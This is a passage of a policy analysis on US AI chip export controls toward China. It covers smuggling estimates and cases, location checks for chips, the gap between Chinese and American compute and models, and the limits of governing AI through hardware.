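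Epoch AI reached this figure by two methods. The first starts with chips that prosecutors or journalists say went missing or were sent on illegally, which add up to about 282,000 H100-equivalents. Nearly nine-tenths of that total comes from two cases, one involving servers from the American manufacturer Supermicro and the other involving Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company.

A simplified version of the calculation shows how the result depends on the guesses:

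1. Suppose that three-quarters of the Supermicro chips, half of the missing Megaspeed chips and all the others reached China. That makes about 190,000.
2. Take off a fifth for errors in the reports, which leaves about 150,000.
3. Suppose that the known cases are a quarter of all smuggling. The total is then about 600,000.

Epoch AI ran a more detailed version of the estimate many times with different values and got a median of 530,000. The estimate depends most on the share of smuggling that is detected. If that share were a half, the simplified total would be 300,000, and if it were a tenth, 1.5 million. Epoch AI's central guess of a quarter is based partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud, so it is not a measurement of the chip trade.

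The second method estimates sales inside China. Selling these chips is not illegal there, so dealers advertise openly enough for reporters to count the dealers. The Wall Street Journal found more than 70 distributors in 2024, and The New York Times found nearly 100 shops that claimed to sell the chips. Epoch AI multiplied the likely number of dealers by the likely sales of each, from about 200 to 12,000 chips a year, and added an allowance for buyers who import chips without a dealer. This gave a median estimate of 700,000 chips.

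| Estimate | Period | Central figure | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 2024 | About 140,000 chips | 10,000 to several hundred thousand |
| ChinaTalk | 2024–2025 | 452,000 H100-equivalents | 194,000–1.3 million |
| Epoch AI | Through 2025 | 660,000 H100-equivalents | 290,000–1.6 million |

The earliest estimate comes from CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank. Agreement among the CNAS, ChinaTalk and Epoch AI estimates is weaker evidence than it seems, because ChinaTalk started from the CNAS figure for 2024 and Epoch AI borrowed part of the CNAS method for its count of dealers. C4ADS (2026), a research group, used different evidence, including Chinese government records and Southeast Asian trade data, and identified three likely routes for restricted Nvidia chips, one of them direct purchases by universities and research institutions. A total in the hundreds of thousands therefore seems well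 supported, but nobody can say with confidence whether it is nearer 300,000 or a million.

### The main cases

In 2026 US prosecutors charged three men linked to Supermicro, including an executive, with conspiring to smuggle chips to China. Prosecutors allege that servers worth $2.5 billion went to a company that passed most of them on to China. The indictment specifies only $510 million worth as having arrived there, in April and May 2025, but Epoch AI interprets other passages to mean that at least half of the $2.5 billion total did.

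The Megaspeed case rests on a gap of about 50,000 Nvidia chips. The company imported at least 136,000 between 2023 and November 2025, but Nvidia found equipment equivalent to about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. The missing chips might be in storage or in China. US and Singaporean authorities are investigating, and CNA's *US chip export curbs test Southeast Asia’s AI ambitions* reports that Megaspeed describes its business as legitimate and lawful.

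Other cases are smaller. In August 2025, prosecutors in Los Angeles charged two people with sending Nvidia chips to China through Southeast Asia over nearly three years. On 1 October 2026, police arrested the owner of Earthmade Computer, a Californian server business, over alleged shipments worth more than $300 million. Rajaraman, Ladd and colleagues (2026) point out in *5G CATS* that investigators had to reconstruct these shipments from trade and payment records months or years later. By then the buyers had presumably been using the chips for some time. Court-tested numbers are rarer than alleged ones, but a plea deal in a case involving the company Hao Global indicates that 1,776 chips reached China.

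The penalties look small compared with the trade. BIS announced nearly $420 million in penalties and forfeitures for smuggling semiconductor technology to China in the year to May 2026, according to Fortune (2026). Of this, $252 million was a fine on Applied Materials for shipping chipmaking equipment, which leaves about $168 million for everything else. Epoch AI's median estimate for 2025 alone is 480,000 smuggled H100-equivalents. At the prices in the Supermicro case, about $17,700 each, those chips would have cost $8.5 billion. The remaining $168 million is about 2% of that, while dealers in China may charge 1.5 to 2 times the manufacturer's price. Prison sentences are probably the stronger deterrent, at least for people within reach of US courts.

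The Trump administration has asked Congress for $450 million for BIS in fiscal 2027. That money would have to pay for writing rules and reviewing licences as well as enforcement. Avellar and Grunewald think BIS would still lack the resources it needs, and recommend methods that companies and outside auditors can carry out.

### Timing a chip's reply

One such method uses the speed of light to check a chip's location. An advanced AI chip holds a unique cryptographic key, so it can sign messages in a way no other chip can. A trusted server at a known place sends the chip a fresh message, the chip signs and returns it, and the server measures the delay. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so the chip can be at most 100 kilometres away for each millisecond of delay.

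If a server in Kuala Lumpur receives the signed reply after 8 milliseconds, the chip must be within 800 kilometres. A chip in Shenzhen, about 2,500 kilometres away, would need at least 25 milliseconds. A fast reply proves that the chip is nearby, but a slow reply doesn't prove that it is far away, because a busy network also delays signals.

The difficulty is deciding how slow a reply may be. If honest chips in Malaysia usually answer within 8 milliseconds but sometimes take 30, a server that accepts anything under 30 would also accept a chip in Shenzhen with a very good connection. Rajaraman and colleagues give the distance a smuggler can hide as:

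hidden distance = speed of light in fibre × (longest accepted delay − shortest honest delay) ÷ 2

One proposal is to put a 5G radio in the chip's package, so that the signal avoids the owner's computers and most of the internet. In simulations, this cut the variation in the timing of honest replies to 2.6 milliseconds, which corresponds to about 260 kilometres. But the simulated mobile network had no other traffic, and the design needs new hardware, so it could not help with chips already sold.

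A cheaper option is to place more servers near the data centres. Avellar and Grunewald cite estimates of less than $1 million to develop the chip's software and $2.5–12.5 million a year to run the servers. Someone who controlled one of the servers could falsify its measurements, so the network would need protection. A fairly rough check would be enough in Malaysia, which is far from China, but in northern Vietnam even a few milliseconds of slack would let a chip in part of southern China pass.

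Developers have already built a rudimentary location check for the H100. Nvidia has confirmed that it is working on its own, which estimates a chip's location from communication delays with Nvidia's servers and will reportedly start with Blackwell chips. It also offers Fleet Intelligence, software that can track processors' locations for US government audits. Eastland reports that Nvidia said on 30 November 2026 that it would require this software from customers outside the United States that are "neoclouds", companies that specialise in renting out AI chips.

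Rajaraman and colleagues criticise Nvidia's opt-in monitoring service because the operator controls the reporting program and can switch it off. A contract that requires the software helps, since Nvidia can ask why a customer has stopped reporting, but it may not help with buyers who get their chips from resellers. A few large distributors supply many small resellers around the world, and under current law Nvidia is not responsible for what they do unless it knows that they intend to divert the chips.

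### What inspections and paperwork add

Timing checks work only when a chip is installed and connected, so they miss theft or resale during shipping. They also can't show who is using a chip. A rented H100 in Malaysia would pass every location check while a Chinese company trained a model on it, so BIS has to enforce the remote-access rule by other means, chiefly customer records. Avellar and Grunewald review several methods that could fill such gaps:

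| Method | What it can show | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Timing checks | That a working chip is within some distance of a server | Chips in transit; who uses a chip |
| On-site inspections | Which chips are in a building that day | Where they go afterwards |
| Live video | Much the same, at lower cost | Faked pictures, including ones made with AI |
| Random return requests | That a chosen chip was nearby when the request came | The chips that nobody asked for |
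| Export documents | Whether the route and buyer match the licence | Forged papers |
| Customer checks | Who owns the buyer before the sale | What the buyer does later |
| Audits of rented capacity | How much computing power each customer received | Customers who secretly act for someone else |

Avellar and Grunewald rate on-site inspections as highly effective but costly. Inspectors also need to know which chips should be in the building. BIS's records show what suppliers shipped over time, not what a data centre holds today, and ordinary record-keeping rules do not require an inventory. Inspections can also fail through deception, as allegedly happened in the Supermicro case. Avellar and Grunewald therefore want inspectors to confirm that machines work, and suggest that they verify the identity of powered-on chips cryptographically.

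On-site checks are also limited by where they take place. Singapore helped US officials check Megaspeed on site in June 2025, but the dispute over the company's missing chips continued. Many of its data centres are in Malaysia, and a check in Singapore would presumably have shown little about them.

Under a random return request, BIS would pick a chip by its serial number and give the owner a day or two to send it to a nearby US embassy or trade office. The short deadline would make it hard to bring a chip back from China in time. BIS would need a register of chips and their owners, which it does not have, and embassy staff who could recognise a fake.

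Random checks are powerful because they do not have to cover many chips. ChinaTalk published an estimate that 5,000 inspections a year would give more than 90% confidence that nobody was smuggling enough chips for a supercomputer. The arithmetic is simple. If one chip in 2,000 is missing, the chance that 5,000 random checks find at least one is:

1 − (1 − 1/2,000)^5,000 ≈ 92%

If 3% of all chips were smuggled, in line with Epoch AI's estimate of smuggled chips' share of the world's computing power, 100 checks would find at least one missing chip about 95% of the time. That would show that smuggling was happening, but BIS would still have to find out who was responsible.

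If each of the 5,000 inspections took two people two days, the programme would need about 90 full-time inspectors, not counting travel or follow-up investigations. Return requests would cost less because nobody would have to visit the data centre.

### The Chip Security Act and the objections to it

The Chip Security Act, one of the three chip bills in the defence package, would make some form of tracking compulsory. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it unanimously in March 2026. The committee's text would require the Commerce Department to mandate location verification for exported AI chips, using techniques that are "feasible and appropriate" when the act becomes law, but it does not prescribe timing checks. Eastland describes the latest version as requiring either location tracking or inventory monitoring that can prevent diversion to countries such as China. If the final text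 keeps that choice, companies might be able to comply with software like Fleet Intelligence and postpone the harder checks.

An industry group that includes Nvidia had called chip tracking untested and possibly infeasible. The H100 prototype and Nvidia's own product make that objection hard to sustain for basic location checks. It is still partly valid for a system meant to withstand a determined smuggler, because nobody has shown that such a system works at scale.

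The cost also seems modest. Even $12.5 million a year is about half a per cent of the $2.4 billion that Nvidia earned from licensed sales to China in one quarter. False alarms could cost more. If a system rejected one valid reply in 1,000 and checked 100,000 chips once a day, it would produce about 100 false alarms daily. Rajaraman and colleagues would therefore flag a chip only if it failed at least nine of 1,000 checks.

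The security objection is that any new channel into a chip gives hackers something to attack. In 2025 Nvidia argued publicly against building "backdoors" or "kill switches" into its products. A location check needs neither, because the chip only has to sign a short message, which it can do without revealing its owner's data or accepting a command to shut down. The risk grows if governments later add on-chip limits on computation. Even without such limits, badly written software could create a weakness, so outside experts should be able to test it.

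Foreign buyers may not accept that distinction. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged security risks in the H20, after American lawmakers had called for chip tracking. Data centre operators in Malaysia or Brazil might also dislike reporting to servers that an American company runs for the US government. Auditors from several countries could make the checks easier to accept, though BIS would have to share information with them. Nvidia's role would also be awkward, since it would be checking customers whose orders it wants to keep.

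Some buyers might choose Chinese chips to avoid tracking, but this risk seems minor while Nvidia's chips are much better and most of its largest foreign customers are not trying to hide where they are. The act would do less about chips already in China, because smugglers' customers have no reason to install software that would reveal the chips.

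## How much have the controls limited China's computing power?

China's AI developers have far less computing power than their American rivals, but their best models are only about half a year behind. Supporters of the controls usually stress the shortage, while critics stress the small lag. To judge the controls, it helps to ask separately how many chips China has, how good they are, and what its developers achieve with them. It is harder to estimate how different the answers would be without the controls.

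### How much compute China has

Huawei is China's leading designer of AI chips, and its data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, is one of the largest in the country. In *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) estimated the site's computing power from satellite images. They counted and measured the cooling units to work out how much heat each building could shed, and therefore how much power its servers could draw. Four buildings had enough cooling for AI servers, with a combined capacity of 286 megawatts. The site's substation and backup generators gave broadly similar figures, 304 and 230 megawatts, according to Xataka's *China tiene la energía, pero no los chips*.

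Three of the four buildings at Horinger were running by August 2026, judging by the blur of moving fans in satellite images. The images don't show the chips inside, so Cottier and Bye inferred them from Huawei's sales, allowing four months between sale and installation. They estimated that the site has about 105,000 Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 older 910Bs, which together have the computing power of 81,000 H100s (90% range 36,000 to 141,000). That is roughly 7% of the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest AI data centre, and even the top of the range is only about 12%. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) projects that the site will reach 141,000 H100-equivalents in early 2028, when a building with newer chips should open.

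Horinger holds only about 2% of China's compute, so the national total matters more. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, puts that total at 4.6 million H100-equivalents and expects 8.8 million in 2027, according to ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака*. The current total combines Chinese-made chips, legal imports, smuggled chips and about 1 million H100-equivalents that Chinese companies rent abroad.

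The institute also estimates that the United States has about 16 times as much compute as China for training AI. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* applies that ratio to all AI computing power, for which it is probably too high. It would give the United States about 74 million H100-equivalents, 16 times China's 4.6 million. But the world had only about 22 million at the end of 2025, based on the previous section's estimate that 660,000 smuggled H100-equivalents were about 3% of the world's compute. Nvidia should add about 23 million in 2026, and other chip designers are unlikely to add the remaining 29 million.

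In the same estimate, smuggled chips made up about a third of China's compute, which implies that China had roughly 2 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, or 9% of the world's total. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated that the United States had about 75% of the world's advanced AI chips in 2024 and expected little change through 2027. If that is right, the United States has about eight times as much total compute as China.

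China has enough electricity to run more chips. It has about 24 gigawatts of working data-centre capacity, against 56 in the United States, and has started or announced another 50, according to Világgazdaság's *Kína elképesztő tempót diktál az AI-versenyben* (2026). At Horinger's ratio of chips to power, 24 gigawatts could run about 11 million H100-equivalents, more than twice as many as China has. Much of that capacity serves ordinary websites and business software rather than AI. But a new data centre in the Inner Mongolian city of Ulanqab takes only 12 to 18 months to build, and power there costs less than half as much as in Beijing.

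### What limits Huawei's output

Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, up from 800,000 in 2025. The 2026 chips would equal about 880,000 H100s, less than 4% of the compute that Nvidia will ship. In an article for the Hudson Institute, Feith cites more pessimistic estimates from the Institute for Progress that Huawei will produce only 1–2% as much AI compute as the United States.

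Each chip needs both logic dies and memory. SMIC makes most of Huawei's logic dies without EUV machines. Its best process in mass production fits 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, about half as many as the TSMC process behind Nvidia's newest chips. Many of SMIC's dies also fail. Heffernan's *Sanctions are splitting the AI chip market in two* cites a CNAS estimate that SMIC's yield at 7 nanometres is 26%, compared with 90% at TSMC. The industry estimate given earlier for chips made this way was higher, at 40%.

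Even so, SMIC could probably make enough dies for Huawei's current output. The Ascend 950, Huawei's main AI chip for 2026, has two logic dies of about 400 square millimetres each. A standard wafer holds around 140 such dies, and at a 26% yield about 37 of them work, enough for 18 chips. To make 1.5 million chips a year, SMIC would need about 80,000 wafers, or fewer than 7,000 a month. SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, forecast that SMIC could process 60,000 advanced wafers a month in 2026.

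SMIC also has to make phone processors and other companies' AI chips, so Huawei cannot have all of that capacity. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply* mentions SMIC's difficulty in raising 7-nanometre production. But Epoch AI considers high-bandwidth memory the tighter limit, and its breakdown of Huawei's 2026 production shows how the company has worked around the shortage:

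| Chip | Units in 2026 | Source of memory |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | 750,000 | Slower memory that isn't HBM, probably from CXMT |
| Ascend 910C | 430,000 | HBM left over from stockpiling and smuggling |
| Ascend 950DT | 240,000 | HBM from CXMT and a smaller Chinese maker, XMC |
| Ascend 950DT | 80,000 | HBM smuggled in 2026 |

Chinese companies bought about 13 million stacks of foreign HBM in the last months of 2024, before the US controls on it took effect. Epoch AI expects them to use up the last of it in 2026. Foreign HBM still goes into about a third of Huawei's chips this year. Those chips provide about two-fifths of the computing power, because the 910C, which uses foreign HBM, is faster than the 950.

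Huawei designed the 950PR chip around the shortage of high-bandwidth memory (HBM). A language model first processes the whole prompt, which takes a lot of calculation, and then writes its answer piece by piece, which requires constant reading from memory. The 950PR is meant for the first stage, where slow memory is less of a problem. Huawei saves its HBM for the 950DT, which handles the second stage.

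CXMT is China's main hope for replacing foreign HBM. SemiAnalysis, whose figures Epoch AI uses, expects CXMT to raise its HBM production from 5,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025 to 30,000 at the end of 2026 and 100,000 at the end of 2028. But only a fifth of CXMT's HBM3 is usable, according to Hindustan Times' *America’s new chip controls will hit China’s AI industry hard*. Korean makers began shipping HBM3 in 2022. High yields are hard to reach because HBM is made in stacks, and one bad layer can spoil the whole stack. If a stack has eight layers and each has an 82% chance of working, only about a fifth of the stacks work.

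With Chinese HBM alone, Huawei could make about 1 million H100-equivalents in 2028, only around 1% of Nvidia's output. In Epoch AI's model, Nvidia leads because it has more usable HBM and gets more computing power from each gigabyte. In 2026 it has 73 times as much usable HBM as Huawei could get from Chinese makers and gets 2.7 times as much computing power per gigabyte, so its output is nearly 200 times larger. By 2028, CXMT's growth should cut Nvidia's memory advantage to 11 times, but Nvidia's faster chips should raise its advantage per gigabyte to 9 times, so its output would still be about 100 times larger.

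These forecasts could be wrong because Nvidia has not settled how much memory its 2028 chips will have and CXMT may improve faster than expected. Epoch AI also tried an optimistic case in which China's HBM production grows 18-fold between the end of 2026 and the end of 2030. In that case, Huawei would make 12–18 million H100-equivalents in 2030, less than a fifth of what Nvidia is forecast to make in 2028.

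### How far behind the chips are

The speed of the best chip China can legally buy depends on where BIS sets the limit and how quickly Nvidia's chips surpass it. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) measures progress in Nvidia's data-centre chips released from the mid-2000s through 2025. It analyses the fastest chip of each year separately from the full range. It also excludes the gains Nvidia advertises from switching to lower-precision numbers, which can make progress look nearly twice as fast.

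| Measure | Time to double | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| Speed on 16-bit numbers | 1.43 years | 62% |
| Speed on 32-bit numbers | 1.67 years | 51% |
| Memory size and bandwidth | 3.3–3.4 years | About 23% |
| Price at release | 5 years | 15% |

Del Sozzo and colleagues estimate that controlled chips were 23.6 times as fast as uncontrolled ones, and that the recent policy change could cut that ratio to 3.54. The ratios appear to compare Nvidia's B300 with the H20 and the H200, respectively. If the H20's TPP is about 2,370 and the H200's is about 15,830, both ratios imply a top chip with a TPP of about 56,000, close to the B300's.

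At the 16-bit growth rate, a 23.6-fold gap equals about six and a half years of Nvidia's progress, and a 3.54-fold gap equals about two and a half. A fixed limit also becomes stricter as Nvidia's chips improve. If BIS kept the H200 as the best chip China could buy and Nvidia maintained its pace, the gap would grow from 3.54-fold to about 15-fold in three years.

The smaller gap is mostly theoretical, because Beijing has kept most H200s out and Nvidia has stopped shipping them. For a Chinese company buying at home, Huawei's chips are the more relevant comparison. On 4-bit numbers, Nvidia's B300 is 6.75 times as fast as Huawei's Ascend 950, and Epoch AI expects Nvidia's lead to grow to about 17.5 times in 2027. On 8-bit numbers, the Ascend 950 is about half as fast as Nvidia's H100, a 2022 chip. Huawei's next training chip, the 960DT, is due in early 2027 and should match the H100's speed.

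Comparing chips by raw speed overstates Nvidia's lead for some work. Nvidia's B300 moves data to and from memory only twice as fast as Huawei's 950DT and probably costs about twice as much, so the two may offer about the same memory bandwidth per dollar. Huawei also links more chips together, with 384 in its CloudMatrix system compared with 72 in Nvidia's standard rack. CloudMatrix uses nearly four times as much power as comparable Nvidia systems, according to Tom's Hardware, but this is less of a handicap in Inner Mongolia, where power is easier to get than in Virginia.

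Huawei's software is a more serious weakness that chip specifications do not show. DeepSeek, one of China's best-known AI developers, tried to train its R2 model on Huawei's Ascend chips. Huawei sent engineers to help, but they could not complete a training run, and DeepSeek went back to Nvidia chips, according to Epoch AI.

### How far behind the models are

Analysts usually measure the gap between Chinese and American models by counting the months since American models first reached the best Chinese models' current scores. In autumn 2026, the gap was about six and a half months. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* suggests it could grow to nine. It notes that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scores 65 on one broad index, against 47 for Kimi K3.1 Pro, the leading Chinese model. Some of that difference comes from recently added tests on which Chinese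 models do worse.

Qian, in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, notes that evaluations over the past year have consistently put Chinese models behind American ones. In 2025 many people expected that gap to have closed by now. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) predicted that Chinese models would probably match American ones that year, while the United States kept its lead in total compute. The prediction about compute has proved more accurate.

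Six and a half months is still a small lag for such a large difference in compute. According to *United States vs China* (Heffernan, 2026), the Institute for Progress calculates that a 16-fold advantage in training compute should give the United States a lead of about 13 months. That is just over three months for each doubling of compute. The institute attributes the difference between 13 months and six and a half to distillation, in which a developer trains its model on the outputs of a better one.

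That attribution is plausible but hard to check. China denies that its developers distil American models "aggressively and maliciously". Better algorithms could also account for part of the missing lead, and Chan points out in written testimony to Congress that China's AI industry concentrates on efficiency partly because it lacks compute.

A company short of compute can still train one large model. If all of Horinger ran a single job at 40% of its top speed, it would perform 10^26 operations in about five weeks. With Huawei's software, the job might take two or three times as long. A company with ten such sites could also run many experiments before committing to a design, and still have chips left to serve its users.

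Chinese developers seem to have moved furthest towards domestic chips for running finished models. DeepSeek has been rewriting its software for Ascend, and said in December 2026 that the Ascend 950 already handles substantial live traffic for its V4.1 Flash model. It is less clear how far developers have moved to domestic chips for training. Meituan, a Chinese delivery company, claims to have trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 domestic chips, but Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims* leaves open whether this is technically plausible. Six leading models from four Chinese developers show signs of training on Nvidia's Blackwell chips, according to an analysis by Will DePue, a former OpenAI employee, cited in ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead*. Those companies could only have rented the chips or bought smuggled ones.

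Some Chinese AI developers already expect to slow down. Tencent's president, Martin Lau, told analysts that training its Hunyuan models would take longer, and Zhipu has reportedly delayed releases. The Business Times reported in November 2026, citing unnamed sources, that Moonshot, the maker of Kimi, expects the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses access to overseas Nvidia chips entirely. Longer waits would put Moonshot further behind even if each new model were as close to the frontier as the last. If it released a model every 12 months instead of every six, its newest model would be six months old on average instead of three.

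### What China would have bought without the controls

Nobody can observe how many chips Chinese companies would have bought in an open market, but there are three rough ways to guess.

Prices offer one way to estimate the controls' effect. The AI Futures Project tentatively estimated that compute costs Chinese companies about 60% more than it would without the controls. If they had spent the same money at the lower price, they would now have about 7.4 million H100-equivalents instead of 4.6 million. Dealers sell smuggled chips for 1.5 to 2 times the manufacturer's price, which fits that estimate fairly well.

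Another approach is to ask what Nvidia could have sold. The Council on Foreign Relations considered a case in which the United States exported 3 million H200s to China in 2026, a figure that is an assumption rather than a forecast of demand. It concluded that these exports would give China more computing power than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029. An H200 has the same total processing performance (TPP) as an H100, so the sales would raise the Chinese total to about 7.6 million H100 equivalents.

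China might have few chips mainly because its companies have less money, rather than because of the controls. Goldman Sachs projected that five large American technology companies would invest about $764 billion in 2026, mostly in AI infrastructure, against $102 billion for four Chinese ones. That ratio, about 7.5 to 1, is close to the eight-to-one American lead in total compute. According to 80,000 Hours, China's six leading AI companies together earn about a tenth as much as OpenAI and Anthropic.

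The comparison probably understates the effect of the controls, because a company that can't buy chips has less reason to budget for them, but it does suggest that an open market would not have brought China close to parity. Based on the first two methods, it seems reasonable to guess that China would have 7 or 8 million H100-equivalents without the controls, which would mean that they have reduced its compute by about two-fifths. The loss is probably greater for training frontier models, because the controls also keep China from buying the fastest chips for large clusters at home.

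Beijing itself has caused some of the recent loss. Heffernan reports that Chinese regulators have told new state-funded data centres to use only domestic chips, and that others can get lower taxes and cheaper power and water if they choose Chinese processors. Beijing might not have adopted these policies if it had trusted American supply, but they would continue for a while even if Washington lifted every control.

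### How much the leaks gave back

The Institute for Progress estimates that chips rented abroad provide nearly a quarter of China's compute and smuggled chips another fifth, together about 2 million H100-equivalents. Without them China would have about 2.7 million, since Huawei already sells all it can make and could not have replaced them. So the controls as enforced have reduced China's compute by perhaps 3 million H100-equivalents, and perfect enforcement might have reduced it by 5 million.

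The share of China's compute that comes from rented chips is uncertain. ChinaTalk estimated in April 2026 that it was more than a third, then lowered the figure to about a fifth after building a new model. It thinks rented chips matter more for advanced training, where they provide a third of the usable compute, because they are in larger clusters than Chinese-made chips are.

ChinaTalk expects the new rule on remote access to add six months to the American lead in compute, if Commerce enforces it. The effect on models could be smaller. Losing a third of the compute for advanced training is a setback of a little over half a doubling. At just over three months per doubling, Chinese models would fall about two months further behind. This estimate assumes that distillation stays as useful as before, but American companies are trying to prevent it.

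Stockpiles mostly delayed the effect of the controls. Besides the foreign HBM, Huawei had about $500 million of wafers obtained from TSMC through Sophgo. Those supplies supported much of its 2025 production, so for a year or two Chinese output appeared stronger than domestic factories could sustain. In 2025 a Huawei executive claimed that Chinese chip companies had largely overcome the US curbs, according to Geopolitechs' *Huawei Executive*. A year later Huawei's rotating chairman, Eric Xu, said the company could not even meet demand in China and had no plans for a full expansion abroad.

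### Whether the controls sped up Chinese chipmaking

The chip controls gave Huawei customers it might not have won otherwise. Huawei expected about $12 billion in AI chip revenue this year as Nvidia's share of the Chinese market fell to zero, according to Tom's Hardware. Chinese developers who have to use Huawei's Ascend chips also find faults in the chips' software. Epoch AI thinks this could help Huawei, as working with American developers has long helped Nvidia. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* made a similar argument in October 2025, when Chinese chips were already running popular models and starting to train new ones.

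But the controls on tools and HBM work against this effect. Extra orders do not help Huawei make more chips while it lacks HBM, and it cannot buy the EUV machines that would let it make denser dies. *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China*, from the Institute for Progress, argues against selling American chips because Huawei cannot meet demand anyway, so it would lose few orders to Nvidia and every imported chip would add to China's total computing power.

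That argument is convincing for the next two or three years. It is weaker for the 2030s, because revenue and software experience take time to have an effect. China was also working on its own AI chips before the controls, so only part of its progress since then is a response to them. The clearest sign of acceleration may be in packaging, where Huawei plans to stack logic dies to make up for SMIC's older process. Many of the tools it needs for this are outside the US controls. Huawei's first AI chip made this way is due in 2030, two years after Nvidia's first stacked design.

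### What each side can say, and what would settle it

Anthropic calls the controls "incredibly successful" and argues that Chinese developers have come close to their American rivals only through talent, loopholes in the controls and distillation of American models. Anthropic has an interest in this conclusion because it competes with those developers, but much of the independent evidence supports it. Huawei is short of HBM, which the United States restricts, and a lack of EUV machines holds SMIC back. China's leading models also appear to depend on American chips that the controls were supposed to stop their developers from buying.

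Critics can reply that compute is only a means to an end. After four years of controls, Chinese models are about six months behind American ones, and Chinese companies have learned to use compute more efficiently. Smaller budgets, rather than the controls, might explain most of the gap in chips. In exchange for that small lead, American companies have lost most of the large Chinese market, where Huawei is now protected from their competition.

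The evidence that the controls have held China back is stronger for hardware than for models. Huawei's memory shortage is hard to explain without the controls, whereas the six-month lag in models could reflect differences in money, data and talent as well as compute. The controls may also have had less time to work than their age suggests, because stockpiles and rented chips covered part of the shortage until this year.

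The best test of whether lost compute or American defences against distillation do more to slow Chinese AI companies may come after 17 February 2027, when the remote-access rule starts to apply to existing data centres. Moonshot and Zhipu depend heavily on outside supply, while Alibaba and ByteDance are believed to have large stockpiles of Nvidia chips. All four face the same defences against distillation. If the two smaller companies fall behind the larger ones during 2027, lost compute is the likely cause, but if all four slow down equally, distillation probably mattered more.

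Rental prices would show how scarce chips are in China. If an hour on an H100 costs much more in Shanghai than in Tokyo, the controls are still limiting supply. A shrinking difference would mean that smuggling or domestic production was easing the shortage. CXMT's HBM yield is the most important indicator for domestic production. At a yield of 60% instead of 20%, the same wafers would provide enough memory for three times as many Ascend chips, and Huawei would reach Epoch AI's 2028 forecast well ahead of time.

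## What do the controls show about governing AI through hardware?

The United States aims its chip controls mainly at China, but the argument for compute governance applies to anyone who builds advanced AI. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) gives one of the fullest statements of that argument. It compares compute with the other technical inputs to AI, data and algorithms. Once someone publishes an algorithm, others can copy it for almost nothing. In the 1970s the US government tried and failed to restrict access to the RSA encryption algorithm. Chips are much harder to copy, and two users can't both have a chip's full computing power at once.

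The argument comes down to three premises and a conclusion:

1. The most capable AI models need a great deal of compute.
2. Governments can detect large amounts of compute, count it and withhold it.
3. Only a few companies can make the chips and the machines behind them.
4. Therefore, whoever controls the supply can influence who builds advanced AI and on what terms.

The conclusion is about power, and it supports a claim that AI will be safer only if we also assume that those who control the supply will use it for safety and keep doing so. Supporters often leave this assumption unstated, but Sastry and colleagues do not take it for granted. They list concentration of power among the risks and warn that design details could decide whether a policy does more good than harm.

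### How the premises have held up

Sastry and colleagues found that the compute used to train notable models doubled about every six months from 2010 and grew 350 million-fold over 13 years. The record since then supports the first premise, but less strongly than those figures suggest. Chinese developers are only about half a year behind with perhaps a sixteenth of the training compute. But they have gone to great trouble to rent or smuggle Nvidia chips, which would make little sense if compute did not matter.

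The second premise combines three abilities, which have not worked equally well. Measuring a chip's computing power works best, since BIS can calculate its TPP from its specifications. Analysts can detect large buildings but not what is inside them. They found Huawei's Horinger site from space, but the top of their range for its computing power is four times the bottom. Even a complete inventory of data centres would not show which models customers train in them, as Sastry and colleagues point out.

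Withholding EUV machines, which depend on one company's support, has worked far better than withholding chips, which pass through many resellers. Sastry and colleagues write that whoever possesses a chip can exclude users, since the owner can disconnect a customer. A government gives up this power when it allows the chip to be exported. BIS's new rule on rented computing power tries to recover some of it, but BIS still has to work through the chip's owner.

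The third premise holds for now, since Huawei's output is still tiny compared with Nvidia's. But the few companies that matter are spread over several countries, so no single government controls the supply. The United States depends on its allies' agreement or on threats it would rather not carry out.

The evidence is weakest for the unstated premise that governments will use their control over chips to govern how AI is developed. US officials have relaxed controls in exchange for revenue and for rare earths, and none of the main published conditions on H200 sales concerns how a buyer trains or tests its models.

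BIS has always described the controls as a national security measure, and they may be serving that purpose reasonably well. The criticism is only that they give little reason to expect a government with power over compute to use it to make AI development safer, including in its own country.

### How fast the compute requirement falls

Better algorithms also complicate compute governance, because they let developers reach the same capability with less compute. If the compute required falls sixfold a year, a capability that needs 10^26 operations today will need about 2.8 × 10^24 in two years.

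Estimates of the rate range from threefold to 60-fold a year, according to *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026). The low end is close to a 2024 estimate by Ho and colleagues at Epoch AI, who found that the compute language models needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho and colleagues, 2025) puts the gain at about sixfold a year.

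To show what these rates would mean in practice, the table uses BIS's limit on renting to Chinese companies, about 758 H100s. The last column assumes the chips run at 40% of their top speed.

| Yearly gain | Operations needed in two years | Time on 758 H100s |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10^26 | Over 10 years |
| Threefold | 1.1 × 10^25 | 14 months |
| Sixfold | 2.8 × 10^24 | 3.5 months |
| 60-fold | 2.8 × 10^22 | About a day |

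By late 2028, a cluster much too small to train a leading model today could train one as capable as today's leading models in a few months, if its users had the latest methods.

Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports Anthropic figures showing that most Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, including some that set new performance records. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act both use 10^26 operations as the threshold for frontier models, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). Some of the most capable models in the world may therefore not count as frontier models under either law.

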